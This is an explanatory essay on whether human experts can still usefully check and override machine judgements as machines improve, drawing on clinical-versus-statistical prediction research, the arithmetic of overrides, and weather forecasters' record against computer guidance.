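# Whether human experts can still judge machine output as machines improve

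## What it takes to check a machine's judgement

In many professions, a person checks a machine's answer before anyone acts on it. Doctors read scans that software has already marked, judges see a computed risk score before they set bail, and editors receive papers that AI systems wrote. Checking here means deciding whether a given answer is right or good, rather than producing one. A checker who replaces the machine's answer with their own overrides it.

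Having a person check a machine's output protects people only if the checker can recognise a bad answer. That ability has been in doubt since 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical formulas made better predictions than trained clinicians. The doubt has grown as AI systems take on work that few specialists could do themselves.

### Three questions that people run together

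People arguing about human oversight tend to mix up three questions: whether the expert or the machine judges better alone, whether the expert can tell when the machine is wrong, and whether letting the expert override the machine improves the result.

A researcher can test whether an expert or a machine judges better alone by giving both the same cases and scoring them against ground truth, a correct answer that comes from neither of them. An expert who scores lower than the machine can still be useful as a checker. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give an example from chess in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Players such as Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that weaker grandmasters could not find on their own, but those grandmasters could still recognise that an idea was sound once somebody led them through it.

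People who can tell good advice from bad accept right answers more often than wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct from incorrect AI advice and acting on the difference. The difference in acceptance rates can be small. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants were given AI suggestions on a low-confidence subset of 122 questions, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Participants accepted the suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

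Judging whether overrides help also requires comparing the result after overrides with the machine's score on its own. Studies often report that experts with AI beat experts without it, which can be true even when the overrides make the results worse overall. Complementarity, the stricter result in which a person and a machine together do better than either does alone, seems to be the exception. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two. But in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where reviewers went requirement by requirement through rulings against defendants who never answered the claim, they caught most of the AI's mistakes, and reviewer and AI together generally beat both the unaided reviewer and the AI alone.

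### Ways of checking

The most obvious check is for an expert to redo the work and compare answers. This takes as much effort as the original work, and it becomes less useful once the machine is better than the expert. Suppose an expert gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, the machine gets 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions in a hundred, and the expert will be right on 4 of those 23. A disagreement is then a good reason to look at the case again, but on its own it is a poor reason to override the machine.

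Sometimes checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave that answer anyway, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective schools. So an easy check helps only if people bother to do it. Outside puzzles, researchers still dispute how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one.

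A checker can also inspect the machine's reasoning. This works when the steps are few and the checker understands each one, but it works less well with long records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer and leaves a trace of its actions. People reading the standard trace missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

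Evaluators can avoid these problems by waiting for the outcome, when there is one. In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts fields by what evaluators can use to judge the work. Some fields have a number to increase, and ordinary science has experiments and formal methods. In philosophy or futurism, people think and argue but never get an answer to check against, and Carlsmith finds the human record of evaluation weakest in these fields.

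In fields without outcomes to check against, evaluators often judge machines by experts' verdicts. Manheim explains in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that if doctors' readings define the right answer, a program loses points for detecting a cancer no doctor can see. To show that the program was right, someone would have to check a year later which patients fell ill. Chess programs don't have this problem because they can be judged by whether they win.

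### Judging the source

An expert who cannot redo a machine's work, follow it, or wait for the outcome can only ask how far the machine deserves trust. Philosophers have worked on the human version of this problem. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice with no usable opinion on a matter could justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. An expert checking a stronger machine knows more than a novice, but is closer to the novice's position on the questions where the machine is stronger.

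Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past record. Arguments are of limited help because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, though Goldman warns that a polished debater may give the same impression without the knowledge. This warning matters more with language models, which write fluently even when they are wrong. Evidence of interest is easier to find. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

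Judging a claim by how many experts agree with it is trickier. How much a second expert's agreement should add depends on a ratio: the chance that the second would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the second would agree if it were false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes is equally likely to agree either way, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. By the same reasoning, agreement from a second AI model is weak evidence that the first is right if the second tends to make the same mistakes. The philosopher David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, it seems hard to deny that agreement adds nothing when the second expert merely repeats the first.

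Goldman puts most weight on an expert's track record. He argues that novices can check it, even though scoring past answers seems to require the expertise they lack, because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be plain to everybody later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether an eclipse would darken Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see whether it does. Likewise, a person who could never have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can see that it runs again. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things before they become plain must have some method, and a novice can know this without knowing the method.

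A machine's track record covers only questions whose answers later became clear. Using it to judge the machine's answers to other questions assumes that skill carries over, which may be wrong. Kahneman and Klein find that professionals usually have "fractionated expertise", meaning real skill in some of their tasks and none in others, and nothing suggests that machines are different. An auditor, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly.

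### What experience can teach a checker

In practice, much checking relies on a feeling that something looks wrong. Kahneman and Klein wrote their paper to work out when such feelings deserve trust, and they had started from opposite views of intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who assessed a burning building and usually needed to consider only one plan. Kahneman had evaluated officer candidates in the Israeli army and felt sure of each verdict, but results from the training school showed that his verdicts predicted almost nothing.

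They agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback on how their judgements turned out. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a developing infection before the blood tests came back positive. People who pick stocks or forecast politics decades ahead fail the first condition, so more years in the job do not help. Confidence does not make up for a missing condition, because people can't tell from the feeling alone whether an intuition is right.

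The quality of the feedback matters as much as the amount. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind when feedback is plentiful, accurate and tied to the judgement it concerns, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their standard example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues before each diagnosis and was always right, because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

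A more ordinary example from Hogarth and colleagues probably matters more for oversight. A manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, and so never sees how the rejected ones would have done. If those hired also get excellent mentors, their good results make the test look even better. Hogarth and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned.

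A doctor who dismisses a program's warning and sends the patient home may never find out whether the warning was right. A checker can also know medicine thoroughly but have had little chance to learn how this particular program fails, and what they have learned can go out of date with the next version.

### The arithmetic of overriding

A simple sum connects the expert's ability to spot errors with the value of letting the expert act on it. Take a question with two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one automatically gives the right one. The machine errs at rate e. The expert overrides a share d of its errors and a share f of its correct answers. Overriding then changes accuracy by

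e·d − (1 − e)·f

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from a study. They are for an expert who catches 60% of the machine's errors (d = 0.6) and wrongly rejects 10% of its good answers (f = 0.1).

| Machine's error rate | Machine alone | Errors fixed | Good answers spoiled | After overrides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 18 points | 7 points | 81% | +11 points |
| 1/7 (about 14%) | 85.7% | 8.6 points | 8.6 points | 85.7% | 0 |
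| 5% | 95% | 3 points | 9.5 points | 88.5% | −6.5 points |
| 1% | 99% | 0.6 points | 9.9 points | 89.7% | −9.3 points |

The break-even error rate is f/(d + f), here 1/7. When the machine errs less often than this, more than half of the expert's overrides replace right answers. The expert in the table stays equally skilled throughout, and starts to do more harm than good only because the machine improves. An organisation could easily miss this, because the accuracy of the pair keeps rising down the table. To break even against a machine that errs 5% of the time, the expert would have to cut f from 10% to about 3%.

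How often people override a machine is, by itself, a poor measure of how well they judge its answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who overrides a third of its answers. Together they could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time, depending on which answers the person overrides.

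Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether asking prices were reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Participants corrected an AI error in 9.7% of trials and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 20.8%, so they ended at about 64%, eleven points below the AI alone. They corrected about 39% of the AI's errors (d) and spoiled about 28% of its right answers (f). At these rates, people would improve only on an AI that erred on more than about 42% of listings. Participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but far too little to improve on an AI this accurate.

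Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations. They accepted correct advice more often than those who saw only the overall verdict (77% against 68%) but caught fewer errors (35% against 44%). Their accuracy still rose, because the advice was mostly right and they agreed with it more often. The researchers excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, who might well have done better.

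The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up appointment. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the expert in the table is still worth having when each machine error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a correct answer the expert spoils. At a 1% error rate, the threshold is 16.5 times. When a question has more than two options, an expert can also reject a wrong answer and still not choose the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion then answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

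There is also little reason to expect d to stay constant as e falls. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters with the help of boxes from a mock model. As the boxes became more accurate, participants accepted a larger share of the wrong ones. This resembles the low-prevalence effect in visual search, in which people are more likely to miss a target the rarer it is. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested this effect by adding extra mammograms to a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancers were rare. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. The effect also occurs in airport screeners, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that it is hard to eliminate.

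Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as AI errors become rare, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

### Five candidate conditions

To stay useful as a machine improves, an expert has to keep d high and push f towards zero. Five conditions might make that possible. Tests of these conditions range from psychiatry in the 1950s to mathematics in 2026.

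1. Prompt feedback. The expert soon learns which overrides were right, including what would have happened without them.
2. A check that is cheaper than the work. Without one, checking means redoing, and redoing favours whoever is better at the task.
3. Private information, meaning facts that the expert has and the machine was not given. Even an expert who is much the weaker judge overall can then override rarely and well. If such facts expose a fifth of the errors of a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, and never mislead, the gain is one point.
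4. Skill kept in practice. A checker who no longer does the work may lose the ability that made the checking worth anything.
5. Errors of a kind the expert can recognise. A machine whose rare mistakes look exactly like its good answers gives even a diligent checker nothing to catch hold of.

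## Clinicians against statistical formulas

In the 1950s, a clinician who had to predict whether a patient would recover usually read the file, perhaps held an interview, and then came to a view. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared this with putting the same facts into a fixed rule, such as a table or an equation, and accepting the answer. Meehl called the first method, in which a person combines the facts in their head, clinical prediction, and the second statistical prediction. Both methods can use the same kinds of facts. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, as long as the psychiatrist records it as a rating, and a clinician can weigh test scores in their head.

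Researchers had already made about 20 such comparisons. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest to the sociologist Burgess, who in 1928 reported on 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin tested counsellors who predicted students' first-year college grades. The formula used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had these plus further tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview, but they only matched the formula for women and did worse for men.

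The most lopsided result came from Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions, with weights based on judgement and earlier studies. It placed about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged the outcomes afterwards, which if anything should have helped their score.

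In his review, Meehl found one study in which the clinicians outperformed the formula. Its statistics later turned out to be inflated, and it should have counted as a tie.

### A fair contest

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restates Meehl's two main ground rules. The clinician and the formula should work from exactly the same data, and the formula should not benefit from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. An equation fitted to 50 patients will partly reflect chance patterns in those 50, so its score on them overstates its accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by testing the equation on new cases, using a very large sample, or giving every fact the same weight, which leaves nothing to fit.

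Most researchers followed the rule about chance patterns, but many broke the rule about equal data, nearly always in the clinician's favour. Dawes and colleagues found no study in which the formula had all the clinician's information and more. The result is clear when the formula predicts better despite this disadvantage, but when the clinician predicts better, the extra information may be the reason, and a formula given the same information might have done as well. In one such case, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients, taken their histories and seen their X-rays predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than clinical judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital.

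Comparisons in which the experts have information the formula lacks may be more useful, though, for deciding whether to keep a human checker, because experts at work often do have such information.

### What 136 studies found

Grove and four colleagues published the largest review of these contests in 2000, and Grove and Meehl had summarised it in 1996. The reviewers looked for studies in English since the 1920s that scored at least one human and one mechanical prediction of human behaviour or health. They excluded studies in which the two sides judged different people, and comparisons in which only the clinicians could decline to answer, because the clinicians could have skipped the hard cases. This left 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy.

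The reviewers took the median difference in accuracy within each study and counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly a hit rate of 60% against 50%. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two tied in 64. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no subject or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl think chance and the clinicians' extra information best explain those results.

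Clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula, and their years of professional training made none. Clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the data included an interview. This counts against the idea that the expert's advantage comes from meeting the person. A vivid conversation might well lead someone to neglect duller but more predictive facts.

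A later meta-analysis of 67 studies from 56 years of research also found statistical methods more accurate than mental health practitioners at making predictions. In its most stringent sample, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the kind of formula and the amount of information available to the practitioners and the formulas.

Clinicians and formulas tied in nearly half of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to have the formula make the predictions. But a clinician and a formula with the same score may be wrong about different people, and the score doesn't show whether anyone can tell which of them to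 believe in each case. If each is right on 80 cases in 100 and their errors never overlap, someone who could always tell would get all 100 right.

### Why simple formulas win

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that experts know which facts matter and in which direction each one points, but are bad at adding them up. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) illustrates this with a study by Einhorn of 193 patients who died of Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors rated features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival.

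Experts can lose information by being inconsistent. Suppose a parole officer has a policy that would give the right answer in 80 cases out of 100. In 10 of those 100 cases, the officer departs from the policy for reasons unrelated to the prisoner, such as tiredness or the contrast with the previous file, and gives the opposite answer. On average, this makes 8 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right, so the officer's accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. An equation that copied the policy exactly would still be right 80% of the time. Lapses reduce accuracy more when the policy is better. With a policy that is right 95% of the time, the same number of lapses would lower accuracy by 9 percentage points, to 86%.

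Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that this happens with real clinicians. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used the results of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to rate whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was more likely neurotic or psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then used each equation to predict those diagnoses, and it was usually more accurate than the psychologist it imitated. Dawes says this was true for 26 of the 29 psychologists, while Grove and Meehl say it was true for all of them. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose only from 0.28 to 0.31, but Grove and Meehl report that the effect has appeared in 15 studies of various tasks.

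For ratings on a scale, random inconsistency multiplies an expert's correlation with the truth by the square root of the expert's reliability. Reliability here is the correlation between two sets of ratings the expert gives to the same files. If random error were the only difference between the psychologists and their models, a reliability of about 0.82 would explain the fall from the models' 0.31 to the psychologists' 0.28, so even a fairly consistent judge can be less accurate than the model.

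Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested whether the model preserves an expert's wisdom and removes the noise. For each of several tasks, they built 10,000 equations with random weights, keeping only whether each fact raised or lowered the prediction. They also tried giving every fact an equal weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome. The last column is for an equation fitted to outcomes and then tested on new cases.

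| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

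Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges or better, so the judges' own weights seem to have added little beyond the right direction for each fact. Equal weights beat the models of the judges every time. Random and equal weights can do this well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. If two facts are uncorrelated and on the same scale, a score that counts the first one double correlates 0.80 with a score that counts the second one double. Equal weights even beat fitted weights when data were scarce, as with the grades, which covered 90 students with 10 facts about each, but fitted weights did better with 861 patients.

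These formulas still depend on experts, who chose the facts and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The correlations between predictions and outcomes are also low. Even the best equation for faculty ratings leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the formulas outperform clinicians at tasks that neither does well.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for models of the officers. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after correcting for some very skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models outperformed their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

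More practice with feedback did not close the gap either. In a 1965 study, Goldberg told judges immediately after each of 861 judgements whether they were right, and they were still much less accurate than an equation that gave equal weight to four scores. Feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition, but it evidently isn't enough when the cues are this weak. According to Grove and Meehl, feedback brings weaker clinicians closer to better ones but doesn't make the better ones more accurate than the formula.

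### Different thresholds

The strongest evidence for the clinicians comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and throat infections. It compared how many patients the doctors and the rule each cleared of the disease, and how many of the cleared patients actually had it, instead of using a single accuracy score. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the doctors and the rule missed a similar proportion of cases. The rule missed more in 8 comparisons. It missed fewer in the other 2 but also raised more false alarms in both, so no rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients.

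A study of 8,138 emergency patients with a possible clot in the lung shows the usual trade-off between catching clots and clearing patients who don't have one. Doctors caught 71% of the clots and correctly cleared 69% of the patients without one. A rule called PERC caught 96% and correctly cleared 25%. Its designers had made it much more cautious than the doctors. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a missed clot does compared with an unnecessary scan. The same rule can also catch more cases than doctors or fewer, depending on its setting. In a study of children with sore throats, doctors caught 72% of streptococcal infections. One rule caught 99% at its most cautious setting, where it cleared hardly anyone, and 18% at a much less cautious one.

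Sanders and colleagues conclude that differences between doctors and rules probably reflect different thresholds for calling someone ill. Different thresholds may also explain some of the older wins for formulas, where researchers scored only the share of correct answers. They can't explain the correlations in Dawes's table, which don't depend on a cut-off. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 medical studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers who applied a rule afterwards may have known who was ill, which would favour the rule. Many doctors also filled in structured forms, which may have improved their judgement.

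### The broken leg

Most of these studies had clinicians make their own predictions, so they provide much less evidence about whether a clinician who sees the formula's answer can tell when it is wrong. Meehl recognised in 1954 that this must sometimes be possible, and gave an example. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Any sensible person would override the formula. A broken-leg exception is a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a good number of people.

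Clinicians often appeal to this example. Grove and Meehl reply that the clinician and the formula score the same where they agree, so clinicians would beat the formula overall if they were usually right when they disagreed with it. They don't beat it, so most of their disagreements must be mistakes. People fail to notice this because they remember the formula's errors that they could have prevented and forget the correct answers they would have overruled.

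Grove and Meehl then point out a gap in their own argument. Many disagreements arise because clinicians weight the evidence poorly or inconsistently, not because they know special facts, and these disagreements could hide a smaller group of overrides that are nearly always right. The invented figures below, for 1,000 yes-or-no cases, show how.

| | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
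| Disagreements over a real broken leg | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| All other disagreements | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 110 |

The two agree on the remaining 800 cases. Overall, the clinician finishes 20 cases behind the formula, even though the broken-leg overrides are excellent. Forbidding only those overrides would put the clinician another 16 cases behind. If the clinician accepted the formula's answer except in the broken-leg cases, the pair would beat the formula alone by 16 cases. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching clinicians to do roughly this, with a high bar for overriding. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether it works.

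They also doubt that exceptions as clear as a broken leg are common in predictions about behaviour. A hip cast is easy to see, and its effect on a person's evening plans is obvious. A parole board that makes an exception for a prisoner's "new attitude" may misjudge both the attitude and its effect on reoffending.

Dawes ran something close to a search for broken-leg cases in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The psychology department had decided to reject applicants below a cut-off on grades and test scores without further reading. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly added any below it who seemed to have a special strength. The committee did not notice, and rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The test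 was limited because the committee's own ratings were the standard, and nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done.

In a few experiments, people saw a formula's answer or a simple rule and could depart from it. Goldberg gave experts a rule for telling neurosis from psychosis that was right about 70% of the time, and they did worse than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen ran a similar experiment on baseball in 1986. They told participants that, of the candidates for a most valuable player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following the rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups averaged fewer than 14. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have run such experiments in only a few settings.

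They also offer an explanation. Statisticians can split a person's judgements into random error, a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts reproduces, and a consistent remainder, where intuition about unusual combinations of facts should appear. Study after study found that only the weighted-sum part was related to the outcome. If the remainder is unrelated to the truth, adjusting a formula by intuition cannot be expected to improve it. But this analysis covers only facts that the researchers had recorded, so it would leave out a hip cast that nobody had written down.

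Doctors who see the patient are more likely to notice such a thing, and the evidence on them is more mixed. In five of the comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, doctors knew the rule's result and could override it. In a study of 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, a score used alone would have missed about 10% of the cases. Surgeons who saw the score missed none, and they were about as good as the score at avoiding unnecessary operations. In a study of clots in the lung, 13.2% of the patients cleared by the rule alone had a clot, compared with 5.5% of those cleared by doctors who knew its result. For clots in the leg, however, doctors gained nothing by departing from the rule. Of the patients cleared by either the rule or the doctors, 1.4% had a clot, but the rule cleared half of all patients and the doctors only 21%. All the studies behind these comparisons had a high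 risk of bias in how they followed or counted patients, so the evidence that doctors can improve on a rule is encouraging but not firm.

Even a single glaring mistake can lead people to abandon a formula. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who could beat it. If the errors were obvious, the staff could have corrected them and kept using the formula for the other patients.

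Randomised trials come closer to ordinary practice. In *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017) found 27 trials that compared care with and without a diagnostic rule. In most of them, doctors could ignore the rule's advice. Across five trials on sore throats, access to a rule cut antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%. Few trials measured whether patients ended up healthier. The trials also can't show whether overriding the rule helped, because the comparison group had no rule. Two pneumonia trials required doctors to follow the rule, but they too compared it with ordinary care.

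## Weather forecasters and computer guidance

Weather services have the comparison that those medical trials lacked. They keep both the computer's forecast and the amended version a forecaster issued, and they score each against the actual weather.

Forecasters also learn the outcome within days, and their decision does not affect it. Most people who check machine output lack such feedback. By Hogarth and colleagues' definition, forecasters work in about as "kind" an environment as any profession has. If experts in any field can keep improving on a machine as it gets better, weather forecasters should be able to.

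### Working from guidance

Forecasters call computer output "guidance". Most of it comes from numerical models, which use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change from its present state. An ensemble is a set of model forecasts made with different starting conditions or different models. Statistical equations turn a model's output into local forecasts, such as tomorrow's highest temperature at an airport. The long-standing American version is Model Output Statistics, or MOS.

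The US Weather Prediction Center issues national forecasts of rain and temperature. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how its forecasters worked in 2012. For rain in the next 6 to 12 hours, they relied mainly on observations. For rain more than 36 hours ahead, they relied almost entirely on their own blends of several models. They drew lines of equal rainfall by hand, and software turned the drawing into a grid. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, they chose how much weight to give each model, then edited the result at any of 448 points where it looked wrong.

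The center's main measure for rain is the threat score, which is the area where at least an inch of rain was both forecast and observed, divided by the area where that much was forecast, observed or both. If a forecaster marks 40 grid squares for an inch of rain, 35 squares get it, and 15 are in both groups, the score is 15 divided by 60, or 0.25. The human gain is the percentage by which the forecaster's score exceeds the model's.

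### Twenty years of scores

From 1993 to 2012, the forecasters' threat scores for next-day rain were 20% to 40% higher than those of the two main American models. The score of one of those models, the GFS, rose from 0.14 to 0.25. Novak and colleagues estimate that the GFS would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score, while an earlier estimate, for 2001, was 14 years. The forecasters' scores closely followed the models' from year to year, so better guidance explains most of the forecasters' improvement. Their lead over the stronger European model was smaller, at 5% to 15%, but it nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012.

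For temperature, forecasters' gain over MOS shrank over three decades, then recovered to about 5% after they began weighting several models on screen in 2004. Forecasters usually publish later than the models, so part of any gain may come from newer information. That can't explain the whole temperature gain over MOS, because forecasts that forecasters issued four hours before the latest MOS still had errors 4% to 5% smaller.

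These comparisons set a forecaster who has seen several models against a single model, and such a forecaster can win just by averaging. If two forecasts have unrelated errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about 29% smaller. Software can do the averaging too, and it can also correct each model's habitual errors. The center's software kept a running estimate B of each model's error at each place and subtracted it from the next forecast. It updated the estimate with the formula

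B(new) = (1 − w)·B(past) + w·(latest error)

where w was 2%. This works well on a model that is always two degrees too warm. It is slow to deal with a new problem: if an error appears and persists, the software has corrected only half of it after about 34 days.

The forecasters' advantage disappeared when Novak and colleagues compared them with guidance that software had averaged and corrected. In 2012 an automatic blend of rain forecasts did about as well as the forecasters, even for three inches of rain, and was ready an hour before their own forecasts. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, the corrected average of the European ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters. They had that ensemble's output nine hours before their final deadline, so they would have scored better on those days by issuing the corrected average unchanged. Novak and colleagues write that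 the results raise the question of whether human superiority has ended, though the comparison covered only two years and two kinds of weather.

Much of what forecasters had been adding, then, was probably combining and correcting that software could learn to do. Some evidence suggests that they also knew when to intervene. Their slight changes to MOS temperatures reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. These large changes look like the rare, well-chosen overrides that Grove and Meehl hoped clinicians could learn to make. But a forecaster could have made many of them just by noticing that the other models disagreed with MOS, and a good automatic blend would also detect that disagreement.

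### Snellman's warning

Long before software matched their skill, some forecasters worried about how good guidance would affect the people using it. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, chief scientist of the National Weather Service's western region, warned of "meteorological cancer". He wrote that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He thought the incentives encouraged this, because managers criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right. He argued that expecting such forecasters to take over in a crisis was like asking an athlete to perform in big games without ever practising.

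Snellman's early evidence was weak. One series of national weather charts had stopped becoming more accurate after 1969, and forecasts for Chicago had become slightly less accurate for six years before recovering. He acknowledged that the charts might have stopped improving because the models had, and that he needed more information to be confident about the Chicago forecasts.

His own remedy provided better evidence. From December 1975, the western region ranked its offices every week by how much their rain probabilities improved on those from MOS. The ranking used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing for several years, but it widened that winter and, for the later parts of the forecast, was larger than ever before. Because the lead recovered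 within one winter, the forecasters had probably lost motivation rather than skill. However, the evidence covers only that winter, and every office took part, so there was no comparison group.

The later record does not show the decline that Snellman feared. The Weather Prediction Center's threat scores for next-day rain doubled over 50 years, and its forecasters held or increased their lead over individual models. But these forecasters are national specialists whose rain score goes to Congress each year, so they may be the least likely to stop trying. The scores also measure only what forecasters produce with computer guidance. To find out whether they can still analyse the weather themselves, researchers would have to test them without it, as has since been done with AI tools in medicine.

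Novak and colleagues thought the forecasters had learned when to depart from the European model. From experience, they credit a policy of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence is high. Snellman's remedy was nearly the opposite, to involve forecasters in every part of the forecast. Forecasters who rarely change the guidance spoil few good forecasts, but they also get less practice.

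### AI models in the forecast room

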